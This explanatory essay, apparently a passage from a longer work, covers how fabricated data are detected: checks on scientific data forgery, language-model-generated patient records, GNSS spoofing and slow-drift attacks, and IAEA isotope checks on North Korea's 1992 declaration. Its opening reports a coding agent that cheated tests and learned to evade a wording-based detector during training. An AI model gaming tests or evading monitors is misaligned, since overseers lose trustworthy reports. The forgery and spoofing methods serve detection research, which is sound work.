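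*HackTrace* (2026) also studies programs that pass their tests without being correct. Its detector monitors a coding agent's internal activity as the agent writes code, and its dataset includes both tests the agent can see and tests hidden from it. The researchers then used detectors to penalise cheating during training. The agent learned to evade a detector based on the wording of its code. The detector based on internal activity kept working and led to the least cheating, though the researchers have not yet tested it against an adversary trying to defeat it.

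### The cost of fabrication

Outside the laboratory, a forger who writes a hundred related records by hand has to keep 4,950 pairs of records compatible. It is easier to invent a complete state of the world first and calculate every record from it. A forger could make up the flows in the water plant for each hour of a year and use a program to calculate the meter readings, electricity use and invoices. The records would agree automatically, for the same reason that readings of the form H(x + c) do. Writing such a program once required a specialist, but a language model can now do it.

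Traditional checks on scientific data mostly catch people who invent results directly. The GRIM test relies on the fact that the mean of n whole numbers must be a multiple of 1/n. If 25 patients rate their pain in whole numbers, the mean can be 3.44 or 3.48 but not 3.47. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes two related methods. SPRITE reconstructs datasets that could have produced the reported summary, and the Carlisle method checks whether the starting differences between groups in a randomised trial are about as large as chance would produce. In an analysis of 5,087 trials, the Carlisle method flagged about 1.6 per cent of the unretracted trials.

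A forger who simulates individual patients passes the GRIM test automatically, because the simulation calculates the mean from whole numbers. If the simulation also assigns patients to groups at random, the Carlisle method detects nothing unusual. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect tables fabricated by AI, points out that the older checks were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model.

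Editors can find more false data by asking for the individual participants' data behind the averages. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined such data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020, and found false data in 44 per cent of them. But it warns that invented patient records can be statistically plausible and contain no obvious anomalies.

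Language models make such records easy to produce. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, asked GPT-4o for realistic tables of surgical data, giving it instructions but no example records. Their purpose was legitimate, since synthetic records can protect patients' privacy, but a forger could use the same method just as well. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three language models summary statistics for 12 variables from 1,000 real patients with hip fractures, and had each model generate 1,000 records. In one of the resulting datasets, the means differed from their targets by an average of only 0.027 standard deviations.

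Averages are easier to match than the relationships between variables. Twelve variables have 66 pairwise correlations, which the researchers tested separately because they had not supplied them. Someone with real data for comparison can check for relationships like these that a forger had no reason to consider.

Physical laws provide stricter tests. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) examines experimental data invented by a language model. Without guidance, the model produced realistic noise and a strong correlation between voltage and current, but the paper argues that such resemblance to real data cannot show that data obey the underlying law. For example, the voltage across a simple resistor is proportional to the current, so it must be zero when no current flows. Invented readings that follow V = 2 + 3I have a perfect correlation but imply 2 volts at zero current.

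Photographs contain similar constraints. If one small lamp lights a scene, a line drawn from any point of a shadow through the point on the object that casts it leads towards the lamp. In the picture, all these lines meet at one point. Two lines determine that point and each further line can be checked against it, so a picture with many shadows has a lot of redundancy. *GenShield* (2026) instructs a model to check shadows, reflections, perspective and anatomy, while *ClueAegis* (2026) divides the examination into 12 skills and uses separate software to extract the shadows and outline the objects.

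It is hard to know whether these detectors test the physics. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) presents a benchmark of pictures with wrong shadows, missing reflections and floating objects. For each violation, it lists a clue that could reveal the problem without physical reasoning. For example, a shadow moved from another picture may have a visible edge, and removing a shadow may leave an unnaturally smooth patch. A detector that has learned these clues would fail on a picture with equally impossible shadows but no traces of editing. Conversely, a forger who renders a picture from a three-dimensional model gets correct shadows automatically, so the test of the lines finds nothing.

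Automation helps inquirers too, because software can examine every table and shadow, not just the few a person has time for. But a forger can run any published check in private and revise the fake until it passes. *GenShield* even corrects the flaws it detects. Automation probably favours the forger when an inquiry considers only the submitted file, but it helps the forger less when the records must match evidence outside that file. A language model can invent a thousand patients in minutes, but it can't add them to the hospital's old pharmacy orders or produce them for an interview.

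### Conditions that favour the inquirer

Inquirers do much better when the forger can't tell what they will check. Suppose a trial reports 100 invented patients, and the forger has prepared supporting documents for 90 of them. An inspector who arrives without warning and asks for the documents of 20 randomly chosen patients will find at least one set missing 90 per cent of the time. If the inspector announces the 20 names a month ahead, the forger needs to prepare only those 20 and will always pass.

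A surprise check must come after the forger has submitted the data and leave no time to create what is missing. The held-out sensors in the vault could fail this requirement, because the system might discover them before acting. A secret signal in a plant's control commands has the same weakness.

The safest check is one invented after the data were faked, because the forger could not have prepared for it. Yudkowsky notes that courts have convicted rapists, and exposed false accusers, on evidence these people did not know they could leave. Samples and original files are therefore worth keeping even when no current test can find anything in them.

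Records fixed before anyone planned the lie restrict a forger just as protected meters on a power grid do, because the false story has to agree with them. Medical researchers create such a record when they state in advance which outcomes a trial will measure. The COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading journals against these earlier statements. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* recounts that the trials had left out some promised outcomes and silently added an average of 5.4 new ones each. No test of the published numbers alone could have shown this. Early records help little, though, if the forger had already planned the deception when making them or can still edit the only copy.

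Records held by people with opposed interests are valuable because falsifying all of them requires the cooperation of someone who would lose by it. If the second company in the water plant falsifies the pipe meters to claim 6 of the first company's 10 litres a second, the total does not change, but the first company loses 60 per cent of its income and has a strong reason to produce its pump records. Those records may be biased too, because the first company would like to be paid for more water than it supplied. If the two companies' records still agree on how the flow was divided, neither company's bias explains the agreement.

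That protection disappears if the companies' interests only seem opposed. The two companies could agree to report 13 and 23 litres a second and make the outlet meter read 36. Each would gain 3 litres a second, and their records would agree. Only the buyer would lose, and it could discover the fraud by measuring how fast its tanks fill.

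## Two practical cases: satellite navigation and nuclear declarations

The buyer in the water example could expose two colluding suppliers by measuring its own tanks, because neither supplier controlled them. Navigators and nuclear inspectors also need evidence that a possible deceiver does not control. A navigator computes a position from radio signals that anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate. An inspector judges a country's account of its plutonium from records and samples that the country provides.

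### How a receiver computes its position

GPS, Galileo and similar systems are global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Each satellite broadcasts a coded signal that shows when it was sent. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, describe how a receiver measures the signal's delay by comparing the incoming code with its own copy. Multiplying the delay by the speed of light gives a distance, called a pseudorange. It differs from the true distance because each microsecond of error in the receiver's clock shifts every pseudorange by about 300 metres.

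The state therefore has four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), so a receiver needs at least four satellites to compute them. Each additional satellite adds a redundant measurement.

Satellite navigation signals are weaker than background radio noise by the time they reach the ground, and the civilian signals have a public format. A jammer drowns the signals out, leaving the receiver without a position, while a spoofer transmits imitations that make the receiver compute a false one.

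### What surplus satellites can reveal

Many receivers use the surplus satellites for a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. Basic RAIM is the same residual test that grid operators use, with the pseudoranges as the measurements and m − 4 degrees of freedom for m satellites.

Suppose a ship can move only east or west, and its receiver uses two satellites low in the west and two low in the east. If the ship moves 500 metres east, the two western pseudoranges grow by 500 metres and the two eastern ones shrink by 500. If the receiver's clock is wrong, all four change by the same amount. Now suppose a fault adds 500 metres to one western signal. The best fit shifts the ship's estimated position 125 metres east, but leaves residuals of 250 and −250 metres on the western signals. Ordinary errors are usually a few metres, so the receiver raises an alarm.

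A spoofer can instead imitate all four signals, adding 500 metres to the pseudoranges of the western pair and subtracting 500 from those of the eastern pair. The ship would measure exactly these pseudoranges if it were 500 metres further east, so the residuals don't change. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) lists self-consistent false signals among the known weaknesses of RAIM.

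Extra satellites offer little protection against this attack. If any four satellites determine the position, two different states differ in at least m − 3 of the m pseudoranges. With eight satellites, RAIM can therefore detect up to four false signals and correct up to two, and an undetectable attack needs at least five. But one transmitter can imitate all eight satellites, whereas meters in guarded substations each need a separate break-in. There is therefore no basis here for assuming that at most q signals are false.

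Digital signatures help only partly. Galileo already offers signal authentication, but Aldeen and colleagues note that most autonomous vehicles in use have older hardware that does not support it. A spoofer can also pick up genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another, which is called meaconing. The signatures remain valid, and the victim's receiver computes the position of the spoofer's antenna. If that antenna is 2 kilometres away, the rebroadcast signals all arrive about 7 microseconds late, and the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock.

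### Sensors that the spoofer does not control

That clock error can reveal the attack. A receiver whose clock drifts by less than a microsecond a day would detect a sudden change of 7 microseconds. Argo and colleagues describe an accidental case at a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, where someone had not properly shut off the output of a signal simulator. Phones within about 10 metres locked on to the simulated signals and showed the wrong date or time. A skilled spoofer can avoid the clock error by synchronising the false signals with the real ones.

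The radio signals may reveal the attack. Satellites are spread across the sky, but false signals from one transmitter all arrive from the same direction. Detecting this requires several antennas, which most vehicles and phones lack. A receiver with one antenna can check for a sudden rise in signal power, but Aldeen and colleagues point out that reflections from buildings also make the power fluctuate, which causes many false alarms in cities.

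Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so a radio spoofer cannot change their measurements. A navigation computer adds up these measurements to estimate how far the vehicle has moved since its last known position, but the errors add up too. A constant error of b in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Inertial sensors are therefore good at exposing a sudden jump in the position given by satellite navigation, but poor at exposing a slow change.

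To detect false GNSS positions, Aldeen and colleagues trained a model to identify a vehicle's current manoeuvre from camera images, speed, acceleration and turning rate, then compared the result with the manoeuvre implied by GNSS. They tested the method on data from drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, adding the false positions afterwards. The method detected every attack that reversed a turn or made a stationary car appear to move, and 88 to 93 per cent of those that froze the reported position of a moving car. They excluded attacks that shift the position without changing the apparent manoeuvre, such as making a car that is driving straight ahead appear to drift into the next lane.

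A map is a weaker check than a camera because the spoofer can use the same map. Argo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spoofed a phone that was giving a driver directions. The driver noticed nothing and ended up as much as a kilometre from the intended destination. Aldeen and colleagues also warn that false routes can follow the real road network. Checking against a map can catch a position in a lake or a building, but not determine which of two plausible roads the car is on.

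### How a slow drift stays below the threshold

Most vehicles combine their sensors in a filter, which predicts the next position from the vehicle's motion and then corrects the prediction with the GNSS position. Suppose the filter corrects a fraction K of the difference each second, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. If the spoofer moves the false position away from the truth by v metres a second, the difference r changes according to

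r(t+1) = (1 − K)r(t) + v.

The gap between the measured and predicted positions levels off at v/K. With K = 0.2 and v = 0.5, it never exceeds 2.5 metres, so a threshold of 3 metres never triggers an alarm. After 11 seconds, the filter's estimate is wrong by more than 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, and after a minute it is wrong by 28 metres. A spoofer who moved the false position 30 metres in one step would set off the alarm immediately.

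The check fails because the filter compares each false position with a prediction corrupted by earlier false positions. Comparing the false positions with an inertial estimate carried forward from before the attack would show the full 30-metre shift after a minute. But even an uncorrupted inertial estimate could be wrong by 18 metres by then, so an attack at half the speed, which would have moved the position 15 metres, could still pass.

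Adding sensors to the filter does not necessarily solve the problem. *Drift with Devil* (Shen and colleagues, 2020) is the classic demonstration, and was the first security study of multi-sensor localisation in self-driving cars. Developers had expected the other sensors to correct for a false GPS signal. The attack, called FusionRipper, waits until the other sensors' readings are uncertain and the filter relies mainly on GPS, then increases the deviation quickly. On recordings of real drives, it pushed the estimated position far enough to send a car off the road with a success rate of over 97 per cent, and into oncoming traffic with a rate of 91.3 per cent. Shen and colleagues suggested using cameras to detect lane markings as a separate safeguard.

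### Detectors and their false alarms

Later detectors are designed to exclude suspect positions from the estimate they use for checking. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, compare GNSS positions with those from Wi-Fi and mobile networks and with data from the device's motion sensors. Their program fits a smooth path through recent positions, constrained by the measured motion, and removes positions it classifies as false before fitting the next stretch. They tested it on recordings from a self-driving car with simulated network positions, and on four Android phones during real spoofing trials at Andøya in Norway.

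The detection rate depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. On the car data, the full system caught about 88 per cent of false positions when it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine ones, and about 99 per cent when it wrongly flagged 10 per cent. These rates apply to single positions, so at the 5 per cent setting a phone that computes one position a second would produce 180 false alarms in an hour of genuine positions. An application would therefore have to wait for several alarms in a row or look for other evidence.

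The system did much worse on the phone data, which came from a village with few transmitters, where network positions were rare and inaccurate. A version that used only network positions caught 36 to 54 per cent of false positions on the phone data at false-alarm rates of 5 to 15 per cent, compared with 81 to 96 per cent on the car data. The system also tries to recover the true position. It reduced the average error from 30 metres to 3 on the car data, but only from 371 to 261 on the phone data, partly because it missed many false positions during long gaps in network coverage. The spoofer in this study cannot forge the network positions but can lengthen such gaps by jamming the networks.

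A second approach is to let weak evidence build up. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, compare the distance between successive GNSS positions with the distance that the vehicle's own sensors measured. They scale the squared difference by its normal size and subtract a tolerated level to get q, then keep a running total,

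a(t) = max(0, ρa(t−1) + q(t)),

where ρ, at most 1, sets how quickly old evidence fades. With ρ = 1, if q averages −0.5 in honest driving, the total keeps returning to zero. If a slow drift raises the average to 0.2, no single value stands out, but the total reaches about 20 after a hundred steps. A neural network then combines the total with the current difference and its rate of change.

With the running total, the detector caught 85 per cent of the false positions in a test set, with a typical delay of 3.5 seconds. Removing the total cut the share caught to 12 per cent and raised the delay to 166 seconds.

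The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the test data:

| Test | Honest positions flagged | Attacks that raised a confirmed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the main dataset | 0.27% | All |
| A second dataset | 1.3% | 75% |
| One continuous drive | 12.7% | Both |

The last figure comes from only two false-alarm episodes, so the long-run rate is uncertain. On the same drive, a conventional detector based on a Kalman filter found both attacks, after an average of 25.5 seconds instead of 35, and raised no false alarms. A second detector from the same team, in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026), recognised both attacks within four sampling steps.

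Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one position in a thousand is false. If a detector catches 85 per cent of the false positions and flags 0.27 per cent of the honest ones, about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. If it flags 12.7 per cent of the honest ones, less than 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

All three teams assume that the attacker cannot alter the vehicle's own sensors. This is reasonable for someone with a radio transmitter at the roadside. It does not hold for a driver who spoofs their own phone, for example to lengthen a paid journey, because the driver can also tamper with the phone's other inputs.

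### Interference with aircraft and ships

Interference is now a routine problem for airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, a news report of November 2026. The report also cites a separate workgroup's estimate that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. Interference events and affected flights are different measures, and neither figure gives the share of flights that were in danger.

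Events in which aircraft lost the GPS signal have risen by 60 per cent since 2023, according to Careen's *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a 2026 presentation for the airline association IATA. A lost signal usually suggests jamming, which the crew can notice, so this figure does not measure successful spoofing.

At sea, the worst recent interference has been around the Strait of Hormuz, where fighting between Iran and the United States began in February 2026. In August, UKMTO, the British office that relays security information to merchant ships, noted in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) that reports of GNSS interference were below their March peak. In late September, JMIC (2026), a multinational maritime information centre, still described interference in the Gulf as recurring. Harding's press article *Ship captains told to refresh navigation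 skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) says that up to 1,000 ships a day were affected in November and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports that the British government has also advised sailors to practise alternatives to GPS.

Ships also broadcast their GNSS positions to one another and to shore stations, so interference with one receiver can mislead others. Some ships deliberately stop broadcasting, which can make traffic counts too low. In September, independent trackers counted fewer than ten ships passing through the strait in each direction, while JMIC quoted US Navy data showing about 30 transits a day. UKMTO warns that its own counts, which rely on the broadcasts, miss ships that have switched off their transmitters. Counts can therefore disagree even if every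 position received is correct.

### North Korea's declaration of 1992

A ship's officer who doubts the satellite position can take a bearing on a lighthouse, but nuclear inspectors who doubt a declaration have to check events that ended years earlier, at sites the declaring state controls.

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect on 10 April 1992. On 4 May the country submitted an initial report on its nuclear material, and inspections began the same month. According to the IAEA's 1993 account, the inspections were meant to verify that the report was correct and to assess whether it was complete. Completeness is much harder to establish, because an inspector can measure whatever a state presents but has to infer what it has left out.

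The report concerned plutonium, which forms when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons in a reactor. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium, leaving liquid waste that contains traces of it. North Korea declared that it had done this only once, in 1990, with damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon, and had obtained about 100 grams. It showed the inspectors the plutonium and liquid waste that it said came from this operation, and they took samples of both.

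The samples provide a test of this account because the plutonium in product and waste from the same batch must match. Fuel first produces plutonium-239, some of which absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Chemical separation hardly changes this share. If the product contains, say, 2 per cent plutonium-240 and the traces in the waste contain 4 per cent, they did not come from the same batch.

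Another ratio, that of americium-241 to plutonium-241, shows when a plant separated the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium that has already formed. The ratio then grows from zero as e^(λt) − 1, where λ is the decay rate of plutonium-241. It reaches about 5 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after three. Plutonium from one reprocessing campaign should therefore all have about the same age since separation.

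The IAEA found that the waste did not match the declared product. In 1993, it told its members that the isotopes in the waste indicated that some undeclared plutonium should exist. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) recounts that the samples indicated three reprocessing campaigns instead of one.

The agency did not treat every discrepancy as a sign of deceit. It noted in its statement that errors in such reports are common and that closer investigation usually resolves them. Such investigation resolved some minor inconsistencies in North Korea's report, but the major ones remained after discussions from the summer of 1992 to a meeting of experts in February 1993.

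### Grams or kilograms

The mismatch showed that the declaration was incomplete, but the IAEA could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. An isotope ratio is the same in a drop of waste as in a full tank, so it does not indicate quantity.

The reactor's capacity gives a rough upper limit on the undeclared plutonium. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security*, reprocessing a complete core of the Yongbyon reactor would yield about 8 kilograms. If North Korea had removed at most one core by then, the undeclared amount could have been anything from almost nothing to about 80 times the declared amount. The upper end would have been enough for a nuclear weapon.

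To narrow this range, the inspectors needed to know how much waste there was. If a plant leaves 1 per cent of the plutonium in the waste, 1 gram there implies that the plant extracted about 100 grams, and 80 grams imply about 8 kilograms. *Accident and metallic plutonium in N.Korea* (1993), in the campaign newsletter Nuclear Monitor, reported that in August 1993 North Korea refused access to two waste stores where the inspectors could have found out the amount.

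The fuel in the reactor offered another test. If the core was the original one, its rods should have shown the effects of the reactor's whole operating life. If North Korea had secretly replaced it, the rods would have been younger. The inspectors needed to sample rods from known positions because neutron exposure varies across the core. In May 1994, IAEA director general Hans Blix warned the United Nations that his inspectors had been unable to take samples properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994).

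The question remained open for years. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited North Korea's refusal to resolve the discrepancies. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported the IAEA's estimate that it would need three to four years of full inspections to reach a judgement. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) stated that the agency still could not verify the declaration made ten years earlier.

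### Reconstructing production from the reactor itself

Steve Fetter, an American physicist, proposed in 1993 that inspectors could check such declarations by reconstructing past production from physical traces, which he called nuclear archaeology. The best-known method uses the graphite blocks that slow down neutrons in reactors like the one at Yongbyon. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) explains that this method estimates the total plutonium produced without other information about the reactor's history.

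Graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the ratio between them falls as

R = R₀e^(−σΦ),

where R₀ is the natural ratio of about 0.25, Φ is the total neutron exposure and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons. If a sample has a ratio of 0.125, half the boron-10 is gone and σΦ is 0.69. A computer model of the reactor then converts the exposure at many sampled points into an amount of plutonium. Because the method uses a ratio, the inspector does not need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained.

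The isotopes in a reactor's graphite core change as the reactor runs, so the evidence of its production exists before a state makes a false declaration. The state can edit a logbook far more easily than it can alter those isotopes. To hide part of its plutonium production, it would have to replace the graphite or keep inspectors away from it.

In 1997, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory applied the method to Trawsfynydd, a power station in Wales. *Forensic Measurements for Nuclear Archaeology* (Rademacher and Göttsche, 2024) returns to that case. Civil reactors of this type make good tests because their operators have no obvious reason to obstruct sampling, but that also means the tests do not include an uncooperative state.

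Graphite measurements show how much plutonium a reactor produced. To work out how much the state extracted, an inspector has to subtract the plutonium still in the fuel, which increases the relative error. Suppose the graphite indicates a total of 40 kilograms, give or take 2, and the fuel still contains 33. The state has then extracted about 7 kilograms, and the uncertainty of 2 kilograms, only 5% of the total, is nearly a third of that amount. The measurement could not reveal a hidden kilogram, or anything about a reactor that the inspectors don't know exists.

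Neutrino detectors could measure the waste directly, without a sample. Radioactive waste emits antineutrinos, which no shielding can block, at a rate that depends on the amount of waste. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* calculates that waste from a full Yongbyon core would be detectable from 25 metres with an exposure of 1 to 2 tonne-years, so a 5-tonne detector would need two to five months. At 100 metres, the required exposure rises to 50 to 200 tonne-years, or 10 to 40 years for the same detector, largely because of the background from the operating reactor nearby. The method would have suited the two disputed waste stores only if North Korea had let inspectors place a detector close to them.

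### Inference from waste and incomplete records

*Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) points out that waste also carries information about how a state operated its reactor, although earlier methods concentrated on the reactor's permanent parts. However, different histories can produce the same isotope ratio. If a tank contains equal amounts of plutonium from two batches, one with 2 per cent plutonium-240 and one with 6 per cent, a sample will show 4 per cent, as would a sample from a single batch with 4 per cent. Inspectors therefore need to measure several isotopes that form and decay at different rates, because a history that fits one ratio by chance will probably not fit another.

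Figueroa and Göttsche (2019), in *Nuclear archaeology*, propose using Bayesian inference for this task. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible operating history. A simulation predicts the isotope ratios for each history, and the analyst multiplies the history's prior probability by the probability of the actual measurements if that history were true. The analyst can then use the resulting range of histories and their probabilities to calculate a range for the plutonium produced. If the measurements cannot distinguish two histories, both remain in the range of histories.

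Researchers have begun to apply the method to North Korea. *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) notes that estimates of the country's stockpile remain very uncertain despite intense scrutiny, and considers how inspectors might use reprocessing waste under a future disarmament agreement. *Nuclear archaeology with reprocessing waste* (Jung, 2026) presents the approach as a general framework for verifying declarations.

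Written records can supply part of the prior. *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Archaeology* proposes combining them with measurements, partly so that each can be checked against the other. It allows for uncertain and incomplete records, and Figueroa and Göttsche likewise aim to reconstruct missing data. A deliberately falsified record is harder to handle because the analyst may not know to trust it less.

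Suppose a state really produced 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the waste measurements correctly indicate 6, with a standard deviation of 2. The state's records claim 2 kilograms, and the inspectors assign this figure a standard deviation of 1. The combined estimate gives the records four times as much weight as the measurements, so it is 2.8 kilograms. The two sources differ by 4 kilograms, which gives a J of 4²/(2² + 1²) = 3.2. This is below the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84, so the false record passes the consistency check, even though it pulls the estimate most of the way from 6 kilograms to 2. Inspectors can avoid this by first estimating production from the physical evidence alone, here 6 kilograms, and reporting that figure alongside the declaration.

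### How the two cases differ

A spoofer at the roadside can control every satellite signal that reaches a car but usually nothing inside the car. A state that makes a false declaration controls the records, the sites and the inspectors' access, but it cannot change how isotopes form and decay. Both can also suppress evidence. The spoofer can jam the Wi-Fi and mobile networks that would expose the false position, and the state can close a waste store to inspectors. A gap in the evidence is suspicious only if an honest party would probably not have left one. Network coverage fails in many villages without any attack, and a state might close a military site to foreigners even if the site contained no plutonium.

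The constraints on the data also differ in strength. A vehicle can go almost anywhere, so a navigation check relies on continuity of motion, and errors in inertial measurements weaken that constraint within minutes. The laws that govern isotopes are much stricter and apply for decades. But they constrain only the material inspectors can sample, so a state can satisfy them by presenting matching product and waste from one campaign and hiding the material from the others. North Korea's declaration failed the test because the product and waste the country presented did not match.

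A contradiction is therefore stronger evidence of false data in the nuclear case. A navigation alarm may result from a reflected signal, a skidding wheel or ordinary noise, and most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Once the IAEA had repeated its analysis and ruled out errors in its samples, the mismatch showed that the account of a single campaign was wrong. It did not show the quantity, or whether the report's writers had meant to deceive.

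A navigator can act on an alarm without knowing what caused it. The crew switches from the satellite position to another source, so a false alarm does little harm if a good alternative is available. Careen therefore recommends that governments keep ground-based radio beacons and landing systems until robust replacements exist. Inspectors have no such substitute. After an alarm, they ask for more access, which the state they suspect can refuse.
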